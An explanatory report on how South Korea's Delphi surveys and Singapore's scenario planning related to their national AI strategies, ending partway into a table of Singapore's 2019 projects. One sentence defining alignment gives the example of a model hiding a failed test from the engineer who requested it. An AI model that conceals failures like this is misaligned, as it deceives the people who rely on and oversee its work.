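# How middle powers used technology foresight to build national AI strategies: Singapore, South Korea, the Gulf states and Malaysia

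## What technology foresight is and why middle powers use it

Technology foresight is the organised study of possible technological futures to inform present decisions. Governments usually give the work to a small specialist office or a research institute. Japan has the longest unbroken record, with its government surveying experts about future technology about every five years since 1971. Singapore, South Korea, Malaysia and the Gulf states (chiefly the United Arab Emirates, with Saudi Arabia and Qatar) also run public foresight programmes, and all of them published national plans for artificial intelligence between 2017 and 2021. Showing that a programme shaped a plan requires a document linking the two, because a government can have a foresight office and still write its AI plan without consulting it.

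### Foresight and forecasting

A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a given date or with a given probability, so anyone can later check whether it was right. Foresight usually involves no such prediction. The British Government Office for Science explains in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, and become less reliable over long periods because the system itself changes, whereas foresight allows for that change from the start. A planner can forecast next winter's electricity demand from twenty earlier winters, but a planner asked in 2018 how much power AI data centres would draw in 2030 had very little past data to project from.

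*Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook from the Centre for Strategic Futures, the foresight unit in Singapore's Prime Minister's Office, borrows the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people do not know the outcome but can measure the odds, while under uncertainty they cannot specify the odds either. The Centre argues that prediction works well enough while patterns hold, and that foresight is for when they break. According to the OECD's *Futures & Foresight*, foresight uses signs of change to challenge what an organisation already believes, without rating how likely those signs are to come true.

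In practice the line is less clean than this. Some methods that everyone counts as foresight produce dates, and a date is a forecast.

### Four methods

In a Delphi survey, the organisers put the same questions to a panel of experts at least twice. Before each later round, they show the panel a summary of the earlier answers so that people can reconsider. Answers stay anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. The output depends on the questions. The Government Office for Science recommends using 12 to 16 experts over three to six months to produce a ranked list of important issues. Japan's surveys are far larger and ask experts to predict dates. The 1992 survey covered 1,149 topics and drew 2,385 responses, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011). The organisers summarised the answers on each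 topic as a median year and the range of the middle half of the replies.

This example, with invented numbers, shows what the second round does. Seven experts each predict the year when a computer will interpret a live conversation between Korean and Malay as well as a professional interpreter does.

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2028 |
| B | 2030 | 2032 |
| C | 2031 | 2033 |
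| D | 2034 | 2035 |
| E | 2038 | 2036 |
| F | 2042 | 2038 |
| G | 2055 | 2055 |
| Median (fourth answer) | 2034 | 2035 |
| Quartiles (second and sixth answers) | 2030 to 2042 | 2032 to 2038 |

In the first round, the quartiles are twelve years apart. After the organisers send round a summary, five of the seven experts move closer to one another, the gap halves to six years, and the median moves from 2034 to 2035. The published date of 2035 looks firmer than 2034 did, although the experts have learned only about each other's opinions and nothing new about machine interpreting. If the machine arrives in 2028, as expert A predicted, the survey will have been seven years out, and the published result won't show that A disagreed.

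In a similar case in Japan, experts answering the 1997 survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. They replied just before February 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in that way. Yokoo treats the miss as typical of the method, because a median can hide the views of a far-sighted minority and is a poor guide to sudden breakthroughs.

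Horizon scanning is a routine search of news, papers and data for early signs of change. Scanners preferably read outside their organisation's usual sources and languages, and if they all read the same things, the method fails without anyone noticing. In the Government Office for Science's version, each scanner writes a one-page note a week on something new, why it matters and how it bears on policy, so ten people produce about sixty notes in six weeks. The team then meets, sorts the notes by likely impact and likelihood, and picks perhaps four to eight developments for a short report. This sorting requires a rough judgement of probability, which the OECD's definition leaves out.

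Scenario planning means writing several different, plausible futures and testing a policy against each. Participants list important forces that could go either way, choose two that are independent of each other and cross them to get four possible worlds. One example in the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) crosses whether Britain leads or follows in innovation with whether nations are open or closed to one another. Participants describe life in each world and name it, without giving a more pleasant name to the one they want. For each world, they then decide whether an existing or proposed policy would still work, need changing or become pointless. A policy that works in all four is safer than one that works only in the world its authors expected.

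A roadmap is a dated list of targets and the steps meant to reach them. Participants start from a goal that somebody has already chosen and work out what has to happen, in what order, who must do it and which steps depend on others. Britain's 2022 plan for self-driving vehicles, for instance, scheduled safety research, legislation and commercial trials in parallel, aiming for a legal framework in 2025. Some foresight bodies also start from a goal. Belhoul (2026), head of the Dubai Future Foundation, writes in *Technology, foresight and the desirable future ahead* that the foundation assesses new technologies by working backwards from a desirable future to the conditions it would require.

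Of the four methods, the roadmap is the easiest for a government to produce without any foresight. Most national AI strategies contain targets and dates, but these are weak evidence that anyone studied alternatives first.

### Why a state that cannot lead in AI tries to guess early

A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI on its own. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that such countries should have their own national strategies, and adds to the definition that they aim to influence how the world develops and governs AI. Writers apply the term loosely. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) notes that it also covers small states, a broader usage that is needed to include Singapore and Qatar.

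Four terms describe what these states lack. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A capable model can still be badly aligned, for example if it hides a failed test from the engineer who requested it.

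National projects in the low billions of dollars will not close the gap in AI resources between middle powers and the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion for American private investment in AI in 2025, and forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

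A state in this position will depend on foreigners for something. *The Great AI Game*, from Vienna's institute for international affairs (oiip), contrasts AI with oil. An oil importer can buy from many sellers, but one or two firms control several essential layers of AI, and no substitute is likely soon. Most governments can choose only which dependence to accept and on what terms. According to Brookings, Japan's Noetra project is building Japanese models for robots and industrial machines and plans to train them on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Japan would control the models but remain exposed to American export rules on the hardware.

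Governments can also lose access to models. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for every user until the American government lifted the controls. Another government could have kept a weaker model running on its own machines as a fallback, but only if it had started preparing well before June, because data centres, power supply and trained staff take years to put in place. A state has a practical reason to guess early because it must commit money before it is clear which shortage will constrain it, and it cannot afford to insure against all of them.

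Foresight also matters when a state chooses which assets to build up for bargaining. Chatham House observes that finding a niche in the AI supply chain, as Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC has done, takes large investment and intelligence about where frontier capabilities are heading. It regards the winning niches of the 2030s as an open question. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) instead recommends that middle powers aim to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies faster and better than others do. Following that advice would still require looking ahead. Leicht's question for governments, as Tom Reed reports it, is what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant.

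### Accuracy and preparation

A foresight exercise can be judged by whether what people expected came true or by whether it left the state better prepared. It can succeed on one measure and fail on the other. A survey might date a technology correctly but go unread in a ministry, while a scenario about a shortage that never came might lead a government to build reserves that prove useful in a different emergency.

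Practitioners say that scenarios should be judged only on how well they help people prepare. The Government Office for Science describes them as neither wrong nor right, and the OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* says much the same of the 25 possible disruptions it sets out for 2030 to 2050. This makes sense because four scenarios built from the opposite ends of two scales are mutually exclusive by design, so at most one can come true in full. If ministers judged scenario writers on whether their scenarios came true, the writers would drop the unlikely futures and write four versions of the one they expected.

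It is fair to judge a set of scenarios by whether its range included what happened, though not by whether any single scenario came true. The Government Office for Science expects parts of different scenarios to come true, and people who have worked through them to recognise the early warning signs. Neither happens if events fall outside all the scenarios. For example, if a ministry's 2018 AI scenarios had differed in trade policy and public trust but all assumed slow technical progress, they would not have helped officials prepare for fast progress.

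The exemption also ends once a ministry makes a decision. If it moves from scenarios to funding a particular number of engineers or a particular kind of chip, it has backed some expectations over others, and those can be judged for accuracy in the usual way.

### What evaluations of foresight have found

The best evidence on the accuracy of technology foresight comes from Japan. Expert panels reviewed the first five national surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, and judged that about 70 per cent of the topics had been fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. That figure can overstate the surveys' accuracy. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, which were often hard to fix, so a topic could count as a success after arriving many years late. The "partly realised" category was also generous. In 2009 the panels applied it to AI that mimics the brain's thought process,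 which the 1992 survey had forecast for 2017. Experts placed some other topics too late. Yokoo reports that between 20 and 30 per cent of the topics they had expected after the review date had already been fully or partly realised.

Checks like these are rare. *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013), a review of national programmes, named Japan as the exception, though South Korea has also scored its own surveys.

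Evidence on preparation is thinner. Cassingena Harper found few formal evaluations, most of them narrow, and explained that later effects are hard to measure because they take years to appear, by which time other policies have affected the same firms and laboratories. Her review gives some support to the modest claims that foresight helps governments set research priorities, brings together people who do not normally work together, and makes agreement more likely. Much of the evidence is testimony. When Dunleavy evaluated Britain's Foresight programme, about half of the survey respondents agreed that its model worked well and about one in ten disagreed. Those answers are useful, but people who took part in a project or used its reports are not neutral judges of whether policy would have been worse without it.

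Researchers have run a few controlled studies of scenario planning, mostly with companies. Phadnis (2017) remarked that there had been little empirical testing of whether the method changes planners' judgement. The studies summarised in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* suggest that it does, since executives who used scenarios judged long-range decisions differently afterwards. However, the studies covered only a single use of scenarios, and a changed judgement is not necessarily a better one. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* reports no significant change in how agile staff at four companies thought their organisation was after about four months of scenario work.

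The UK government's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) reported limited evidence that foresight has an impact in government, and most of the available case studies covered single projects or units. The evidence had hardly improved by 2024, when *Developments and challenges of foresight evaluation*, a review of 186 papers from thirty years, still classed foresight evaluation as an emerging subject and found little work on whether people learn from foresight.

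No one has shown whether national foresight programmes in general lead to better technology policy, so their effect has to be assessed country by country, from documents and dates. According to Cassingena Harper's review, foresight has been useful to policy when its sponsors had close links to the people in charge, those people took part, and the results arrived in time for the decision. Timing is the easiest of these conditions to check, since a strategy cannot have drawn on an exercise that began after it was published.

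## South Korea's expert surveys and its first AI strategy, 1994 to 2019

South Korean law requires the government to survey future technologies every five years and to use the results in science policy. Korea is therefore a good place to look for evidence that foresight produced a national AI strategy. The country has run large Delphi surveys, modelled on Japan's, since 1994, and it published national AI plans in December 2016 and December 2019. It has also checked how many of its early forecasts came true.

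The Korean name for the surveys translates as "science and technology forecasts", but the officials who run them call them "technology foresight" in English. Both names fit, because the surveys identify important technologies and assign a year to each.

### How the surveys work

An expert survey starts with a list of technologies. In 1992 the organisers of the first survey asked about 25,000 Korean scientists and engineers for ideas and received some 30,000, according to *제1회 과학기술예측조사(1995∼2015)* (1994), a summary by the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI), which ran the survey. A committee of 91 people, 48 from universities and only 18 from industry, cut the ideas to 1,127 technologies. Experts who answered the first questionnaire proposed 47 more, for a total of 1,174.

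Later surveys started from society's needs. Choi and Choi (2015), in *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea*, explain that the third survey brought in social scientists and policymakers, and that the fourth worked from eight large trends, including population change and the rise of China. Panels asked what Koreans would need as each trend developed, then which technologies could meet those needs. Specialists could also use patents, research papers and roadmaps to add technologies they expected to emerge whatever society needed. Of the 652 technologies on the fourth list, 601 came from the analysis of needs and 51 from the specialists' additions. Starting from needs suits a better cancer test or a cleaner engine, but it leaves less room for a general-purpose technology such as AI, whose uses may become clear only after it exists.

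The second step is a questionnaire in which each entry describes a technology and the stage it should reach: scientists explain the principle, engineers build a working version, firms start to use it, or it spreads to the general public. One entry in the first survey was the development of a computer that recognises and produces speech. For each entry, the experts estimate the years in which Korea and the leading countries will reach that stage. They also rate the technology's importance, estimate Korea's present level as a percentage of the leader's, identify the main obstacles and say who should do the research. In the first survey, they stated how confident they were in their dates and how well they knew the subject.

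The answers suggest that Korea was catching up. In 1994 the experts most often put its research at 21 to 40 per cent of the advanced countries' level. By the fourth survey, the average was 63.4 per cent of the leading country's level, and the United States led in 495 of the 652 technologies. When the fourth survey asked what the government should do first, 31.6 per cent of respondents chose more research funding, 22.8 per cent more collaboration, 19.5 per cent training and only 7.1 per cent changes to rules and institutions. Researchers can be expected to favour research funding, and they made up most of the respondents to at least the first survey.

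The third step is the second Delphi round, after which the experts can still disagree considerably. In the first survey, the middle half of the final estimates spanned six to ten years for 343 of the 1,174 technologies.

| Survey | Completed | Years covered | Technologies | Replies, round 1 | Replies, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1994 | 1995–2015 | 1,174 | 1,590 | 1,198 |
| Second | 1999 | 2000–2025 | 1,155 | 1,833 | 1,444 |
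| Third | 2004 | 2005–2030 | 761 | 5,414 | 3,322 |
| Fourth | 2011 | to 2035 | 652 | 6,248 | 5,450 |
| Fifth | 2016 | 2016–2040 | 267 | 4,133 | 3,621 |

The number of replies grew, but the response rate fell. STEPI sent the first questionnaire to 4,905 people and about a third answered. For the fourth survey the organisers approached 68,991 experts, according to the official report, *제4회 과학기술예측조사* (2012), so only about 9 per cent took part in the first round. Those who did may have been more enthusiastic about their fields than those who did not.

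The fifth survey ran from 2015 to 2016. *韩国科学技术预测调查及其对我国的启示* (Jin and Fang, 2018), a Chinese study of the Korean system, reports that the survey's organisers also searched 26 million items from four years of Korean news for emerging topics, and tried to estimate when each technology would begin to spread rapidly. They cut the list to 267 technologies, including AI items whose predicted dates can now be compared with what happened.

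### What the law requires

STEPI ran the first survey on its own initiative, but Article 13 of the Framework Act on Science and Technology of 2001 requires the government to forecast trends in science and technology periodically and reflect the results in policy. A decree under the Act sets the interval at five years and requires the Science and Technology Basic Plan, the government's highest-level research plan, to take account of the results. Each new administration writes its own Basic Plan. The decree also assigns the survey to the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), requires the government to publish the findings, and requires ministers to use them when choosing technologies for their own research programmes.

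KISTEP finished the third survey in 2004, four years before the next Basic Plan was due to start, so it revised the survey in 2007 to fit the plan. For the fourth survey, committees responsible for the research budget worked with the ministries that fund research to review its 652 technologies and reduce them to 120 "national strategic technologies", which the third Basic Plan (2013–2017) adopted. Jin and Fang expected the fifth survey to feed into the fourth plan in the same way.

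Few countries can show such a documented link between foresight and policy, but the link is weaker evidence that foresight influenced policy. Choi and Choi, who describe the process, both worked at KISTEP, and their account does not establish what the 120 technologies would have been without a survey. The list was long enough that ministries taking part in the selection could have picked projects they already wanted. The legal duty to "reflect" the results is also loose, because neither the Act nor the decree sets a test for whether a plan has done so.

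### How many forecasts came true

In 2010, before starting the fourth survey, KISTEP asked expert panels in eight fields to check the first two surveys. Korea deserves some credit for this because, as 홍 and 김 observe in *환경 변화를 반영한 미래 유망 기술 재평가 모델 개발*, many countries have drawn up lists of promising technologies but done little to evaluate the results.

Respondents to the first survey had expected 1,119 of the technologies to arrive by 2010. The panels left out ten that they could not judge, mainly because they were worded too vaguely, and sorted the other 1,109 into three groups. They did the same with 615 technologies from the second survey.

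| Result in 2010 | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies assessed | 1,109 | 615 |
| Fully realised | 470 (42.4%) | 264 (42.9%) |
| Partly realised | 331 (29.8%) | 173 (28.1%) |
| Not realised | 308 (27.8%) | 178 (28.9%) |
| Official hit rate (fully or partly) | 72.2% | 71.1% |

The official rate depends heavily on counting partly realised technologies. KISTEP's report defines these as technologies whose descriptions contained several elements, only some of which had come true. Choi and Choi describe the group more broadly, including cases where the concept was unclear or the verdict depended on the assessor's point of view. Without the partly realised technologies, the rates fall from just over 70 per cent to about 42 and 43 per cent.

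Even the lower figures are little guide to how accurate the predicted years were because, as in Japan, a late arrival still counted as a success. A forecast in 1994 that all 1,109 technologies would exist by 2010 would have scored the same 72.2 per cent. KISTEP compared predicted and actual years for the 470 fully realised technologies and found that 52.8 per cent, or about 248, had arrived within three years of the forecast. So of every 100 technologies that the experts expected by 2010, about 72 arrived at least in part, 42 in full, and 22 in full within three years of the predicted date.

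Some of the predicted dates were too late. In machinery and manufacturing, 10 of the 58 fully realised technologies missed their predicted year by eleven years or more. The experts had predicted no dates before 2000 in that field, so a technology that arrived eleven years late would not yet have been realised when the predictions were checked in 2010. These ten must therefore have arrived early, by 1999 at the latest, and perhaps some already existed when the experts answered.

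Longer-range forecasts also came true less often. Among technologies in the first survey, the panels judged 82.6 per cent of those due in six to ten years to be at least partly realised, against 61.4 per cent of those due later. The drop was especially large, from 78.0 to 39.4 per cent, in information, electronics and communications, the field that included computing. This suggests that long-range forecasts of AI may also be unreliable, though only 33 technologies in the field had such distant dates.

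The two surveys' almost identical scores are weak evidence of steady quality because the surveys were not assessed on equal terms. Only the nearer half of the second survey's list was due by 2010, which should have made a high score easier to reach. But the first survey's near-term technologies had at least five extra years in which to arrive late and still count.

### What a hit rate leaves out

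A vaguely worded forecast is easier to count as correct. STEPI's *제1회 과학기술예측조사(1995∼2015년)* (1995) forecast that fault-warning systems in cars would become universal and intelligent by 1999. A panel could easily agree that such systems had become common but argue for a long time about whether they were "intelligent". The entry on the speech computer, due in 2004, raises a similar problem because it sets no standard for how well the computer must understand people.

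Some entries were also easy to predict. In STEPI's *제1회 과학기술예측조사(1995∼2015년)* (1994), respondents rated the 256-megabit memory chip among the most important technologies in its field and expected it to be in use in Korea by 1998. Samsung had announced a working version in August 1994, before the results appeared. The construction experts expected Korea to master the design of nuclear power stations in 1995, the first year of the forecast period. In astronomy and space, 13 of the 24 technologies already existed in the advanced countries, so respondents only had to predict when Korea would have them too.

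A country that is catching up can reasonably plan this way. If a foreign laboratory has already built a device, Korean experts can estimate the cost and time of building their own. But forecasters have no finished product to guide them on what frontier AI will exist in ten years. A good record in forecasting when Korea would match others is therefore weak evidence that the same method can forecast advances in AI.

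The largest gap in the hit rate is that it covers only the technologies the organisers listed. If they had left out one that went on to transform the economy, the rate would not have changed. KISTEP came close to this question when it examined why listed technologies had failed to arrive. Technical difficulty accounted for 33.0 per cent of the reasons, poor economics for 15.8 per cent and the arrival of a substitute for only 3.5 per cent. *제4회 과학기술예측조사* treats the last figure as a sign that unexpected technologies had been uncommon, but the figure counts only those that displaced something on the list. Omitting deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most recent AI, would not have raised the 3.5 per cent unless deep learning had stopped a listed technology from arriving.

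Japan's first five surveys had an overall realisation rate similar to Korea's, but the share that panels judged fully realised ranged from 28 per cent for the first survey down to 10 per cent for the fifth, according to *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所. Korea's 42 per cent looks much better. Part of the difference may be that forecasting is easier for a country that follows others, and part may be that assessors drew the line between "fully" and "partly" realised in different places. The institute used a more careful method for its later *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023). Researchers looked for public evidence that each technology judged realised actually existed, and sent the cases they could not settle objectively to a wider group of experts.

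### Whether better experts give better dates

The 2010 check found that respondents who rated their own expertise as high were less accurate about timing than respondents as a whole. Of the technologies that were realised, 46.4 per cent arrived within three years of the high-expertise group's forecast, against 52.8 per cent for all respondents. Confidence was a better guide than self-rated expertise. The panels judged 87.9 per cent of technologies to be at least partly realised where confidence had been between 41 and 60 out of 100, and 62.4 per cent where it had been 20 or less. Confidence was 40 or below for about four-fifths of the technologies, which a published forecast year alone would not show.

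*A Study on the Analysis of Validity and Reliability of the Delphi* (2009) tested Korean forecasts in information technology and biotechnology for accuracy and for precision, which usually means how closely the answers cluster. Both varied partly by field and level of expertise. Among highly expert respondents, more precise forecasts also tended to be more accurate, and the study suggests using precision as a guide to accuracy. That would help planners, who can see how far experts agree now but must wait years to learn whether they were right. However, some of that agreement may come only from the survey's second round.

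Experts in one country can also agree on a forecast that experts in other countries do not share. *정보통신분야의 델파이 기술예측 국제비교분석* (홍 and 오, 1997) compared Korean, Japanese, German and French surveys in information and communications. The four groups forecast almost the same year for some technologies and very different years for others.

The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), a state research institute, has published a much lower estimate of the method's accuracy. Its press release *빅데이터와 AI기술로 미래 10대 유망기술 예측* (2020) puts the accuracy of expert forecasting methods such as Delphi in the 30 per cent range worldwide, but gives no source or definition for the figure. The release was announcing a rival method, a deep-learning model with a stated accuracy of 86.7 per cent. That number measures something different, because the model predicted which of about 4,500 groups of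 research papers would grow quickly over seven years, which is easier to check than whether a technology has arrived. Still, an accuracy in the thirties is plausible for expert surveys if a hit means full arrival at about the right time, and by KISTEP's own data the first survey did worse than that.

### AlphaGo and the 2016 plan

The fifth survey was still under way when a match of the board game Go in Seoul changed Korean AI policy. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Go has a large following in Korea, and broadcasters showed the games live. Two days after the last game, the government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, in AI over five years and support a research institute financed by Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other large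 companies.

It was unclear at the time how much of the money was new. Korea had already funded AI before the match, including Exobrain, a system for answering questions in Korean that a state institute had been building since 2013. AlphaGo made AI urgent for the government and gave ministers a reason to announce a large programme at once. The announcement cannot have been based on the fifth survey's published results, because KISTEP had not yet finished the survey.

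In December 2016 the government followed with a full plan, the *Mid- to Long-term Master Plan in Preparation for the Intelligent Information Society*. The government used "intelligent information society" to mean one in which AI, combined with data and networks, runs through the whole economy and public life. The plan covered technology, industry and society up to 2030, including changes to schooling and welfare as machines took over some kinds of work. Its best-known figure, an economic gain of up to 460 trillion won by 2030, came from the consultancy McKinsey.

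The timing allows for a link between the fifth survey and the AI plan. KISTEP completed the survey in the same year, and the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning, which was responsible for the surveys, also led work on the plan. Its officials could have used the findings without saying so, but there appears to be no document that connects the two. Jin and Fang set out to show how Korea uses its surveys in a study completed about a year after the plan came out, and they mention the Basic Plans but not the AI plan. The evidence for AlphaGo's influence is stronger, because the announcement came within days of the match and officials referred to it openly.

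### The national strategy of 2019

In May 2018 the government announced a plan to spend 2.2 trillion won on AI research and development over five years, and in January 2019 it adopted a plan to build up the data and AI industries. The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 17 December 2019, combined the ministries' work into nine strategies and 100 tasks.

The AI strategy's immediate origins were political. In July 2019 Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, met President Moon Jae-in and urged Korea to concentrate on AI. In October Moon told a conference of software developers that the government would publish a national strategy by the end of the year. Ministries then had about seven weeks, enough time to assemble existing programmes and proposals but far too little for a new Delphi survey.

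The strategy set three targets for 2030. Korea would rise from tenth to third in the world in digital competitiveness and from thirtieth to tenth in quality of life, and AI would bring up to 455 trillion won in economic gains. Project budgets included about 1 trillion won over ten years for AI chips and about 390 billion won over five years for an AI industrial complex in the city of Gwangju.

None of the strategy's headline targets resembles a result from the national surveys. KISTEP asks respondents when a technology will arrive and how far Korea is behind the leader, and neither answer yields a world ranking or a sum in won. The strategy's chip programme could be indirectly connected to the surveys, since they asked about semiconductors from the start and their lists fed into the Basic Plans that guide research spending. But as with the 2016 plan, no document appears to trace a target,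 task or budget in the strategy to a survey.

Article 13 of the law refers broadly to science and technology policy, which could include an AI strategy, but the decree names only the Basic Plan and the ministries' research programmes. It would also have been hard for ministers to single out AI from the surveys, which covered hundreds of technologies in every field, from fish farming to satellites. The third Basic Plan still had 120 priorities after two rounds of selection. Ministers gave AI priority after a Go match in 2016 and under a president's deadline in 2019.

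The strategy also did not rank its 100 tasks by priority. In November 2020, almost a year after its publication, researchers asked a similar question of a Delphi panel of about thirty experts from companies, universities and research institutes. The experts proposed and rated policies for spreading the use of AI, then compared them in pairs. They ranked training and recruiting AI specialists first, followed by supplying good shared datasets and then investing in basic and next-generation AI research.

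## Singapore's scenario planning and its first AI strategy, to 2019

Singapore's officials do foresight by writing scenarios, whereas South Korea asks thousands of experts to predict when technologies will arrive. The Singaporean unit in charge tries to nudge ministries rather than instruct them. By November 2019, when the government published its first National AI Strategy, officials had produced six sets of national scenarios and had been discussing AI for several years. This work came early enough to influence the strategy, but the documents mostly trace the strategy to Smart Nation, the programme that Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong launched in 2014 to spread data, sensors and digital services through public life.

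### From Shell to the Prime Minister's Office

Singapore learned scenario planning from the oil company Shell, where the planner Pierre Wack had used it in the early 1970s to make managers consider a sharp rise in the oil price. The Ministry of Defence began experimenting in the late 1980s because buying weapons committed it 10 to 15 years ahead. The wider civil service took up the method in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the government opened a Scenario Planning Office.

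That office launched the first National Scenarios in 1997. They dealt mainly with national identity, according to *Conversations for the Future* (2017), the Centre for Strategic Futures' history of its work. In "Hotel Singapore" the country was rich and cosmopolitan, but people came and went like hotel guests. In "A Home Divided" they identified with their own communities and had no larger loyalty. The Centre says these scenarios informed later policy and gives the National Volunteer and Philanthropy Council as an example, but it cites no document showing that the council came out of them.

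Each set of scenarios took more than two years to produce, so the method was slow to respond to shocks such as the SARS epidemic of 2003. In 2004 the government's national security secretariat launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, which built scanning software that agencies in several fields have used.

The government set up the Centre for Strategic Futures in early 2009 as an internal think tank with no day-to-day duties. The Centre began in the Public Service Division of the Prime Minister's Office and moved in July 2015 to the Office's new Strategy Group, whose officials coordinate plans across ministries. The move gave it a clearer view of what ministers were about to decide. It still keeps some distance from them, and says that, like Shell's scenario team, it must be "tolerated but not embraced".

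The Centre also does its own scanning. In 2009 it spent six months compiling a list of 50 emerging issues. The next round took 18 months, too long for fast-moving subjects, so it now compiles five to seven each quarter. Ministries have formed their own futures units, starting with trade and industry in 2006. Manpower and transport followed in 2013, and by 2017 more than a dozen agencies were doing futures work.

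### How officials made the 2035 scenarios

The best-documented exercise is the National Scenarios 2035, which the Centre finished in 2016 or 2017 (its own publications give both years). Officials began by interviewing senior decision-makers to settle the question the scenarios should address and to learn their assumptions. They showed some of them an early list of driving forces, meaning trends likely to affect the answer, to see where the research contradicted their beliefs.

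More than 80 officers from different agencies then researched the driving forces. They separated predetermined elements from critical uncertainties. Predetermined elements change slowly and appear in every scenario, while critical uncertainties could go in very different directions and make the scenarios differ. Population ageing is predetermined, because the Singaporeans who will be 65 or older in 2035 were already adults at the time, but it is uncertain whether families and the state will manage to care for them.

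In earlier exercises, the Centre for Strategic Futures had gone to agencies only after finishing the scenarios. This time it printed its research as a deck of cards, *Driving Forces Cards 2035*, and released it in December 2016 while the team was still writing the scenarios. Each card describes the current situation, what is known and what is not. Officials used the cards in workshops to rank the forces and to ask what they might be missing about those they ranked low.

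A small team wrote three scenarios. One member, Jeanette Kwek, recalled in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight* (2019) that the team argued over "what was plausible and what was obviously just cuckoo". To present the scenarios, the Centre made a video about Adam, who is 29 in 2035 and takes a taxi ride in each one. It also designed a game, which more than a thousand officers have played.

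Each player starts with some money and some social connections, and players must pool these to win opportunities that no one can afford alone. In one of the game's three worlds, opportunities are exclusive and expensive. In another they are scarce and the best are abroad, and in the third they appear and vanish without warning. One social agency adapted the game to show how workers' skills might stop matching the jobs available. The worlds differ in who gets opportunities, but not obviously in what machines can do.

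Finally, the Centre and its partners in the Strategy Group chose strategies to review and asked agencies whether their plans would suit each scenario. The Centre also used its scanning to watch for signs that events were moving towards one of them. Its account names no policy that an agency changed as a result. The scenarios clearly reached many officials, but there is little evidence of what they then did differently.

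### What the Centre wrote about AI before 2020

For much of the 2010s, the Centre for Strategic Futures treated AI mainly as a question about jobs. In its *Future Deck*, a set of cards from about 2012, officials expected the next wave of automation to reach accounting, finance, sales and legal work. They thought people would still be needed to ask the right questions, solve unexpected problems and program the machines.

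This concern led to the clearest documented link between scanning and a ministry. In 2012 the Centre for Strategic Futures assessed more than 300 emerging issues, and decision-makers voted automation and jobs the most worrying. The Centre then studied the issue with the Ministry of Manpower and published the results in *Foresight 2015* (2015). The team combined the ministry's data on work in Singapore with ratings by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of how easily machines could do various American jobs. They concluded that more than a third of the jobs held by Singapore citizens were at risk within 5 to 20 years.

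That figure is a forecast, although the Centre says it does not make predictions. It also depends heavily on the American ratings, which measured what was technically possible, not what firms would choose to do. The team therefore interviewed about 30 business owners, educators and industry professionals. They judged drivers, clerks and security guards most exposed and saw little threat to nurses. The ministry planned a further study of jobs that need little prior training.

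The 2035 cards covered a wider range of topics. On one card, the Centre suggested that AI could replace lawyers, and even friends and romantic partners. On another, it compared digital companies such as Google and Alibaba, which could serve the world from a few locations, to the railway barons. On a third, it asked whether states would stay relevant beside such companies. The Centre had therefore considered a world with a few powerful foreign suppliers, though it was thinking of online platforms rather than AI models. It came closest to considering restricted access when it asked whether the internet might split into incompatible blocs.

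Hannah Chia's essay on AI in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2017*, written after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, raised three problems: AI might make societies far more unequal, people could not see how it reached its conclusions, and nobody knew how to give it sound ethical rules. She wrote that a subway system told to maximise the good might push one person onto the tracks to save five. This is an alignment problem, though she did not use the word. She also argued that the idea of AI outwitting and controlling people "must be a red herring", because the three problems were really about human values. That does not follow, since a machine could raise hard questions about human values and also become more capable than the people in charge of it.

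In September 2018, officials heard a wider range of views from outside experts at a three-day workshop on risk and AI, which the Centre held with two University of Cambridge research centres. Participants discussed artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Kong, Harjani and Lim (2019) report in *A Shared Fate* that one panellist thought researchers would have to understand the human brain before they could build it, because systems trained on large amounts of data lacked real intelligence. Another participant suggested raising such a machine like a child for about 15 years before letting it act on its own.

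Participants also discussed dependence on foreign AI. One warned that countries with strong AI industries might export their systems to countries with weaker ones, creating a sort of "tech colonialism". Another replied that the United States and China were already the main exporters and would almost certainly remain so, and that the question for other countries was how to keep control of their data. No participant is reported to have asked what would happen if an exporter stopped supplying its systems.

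By 2018, the Centre had heard remarks at a workshop about general AI and about reliance on two foreign powers. There is no sign that officials developed either topic into a full scenario and tested a policy against it.

### The strategy of November 2019

Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat launched the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 13 November 2019. The government wanted Singapore to be a leader by 2030 in developing and deploying scalable AI in sectors that mattered to its people and economy. It chose five national projects to start with.

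| Sector | National project | What the government planned |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and logistics | Freight planning | Coordinate the movement of goods between the port, hauliers and warehouses |
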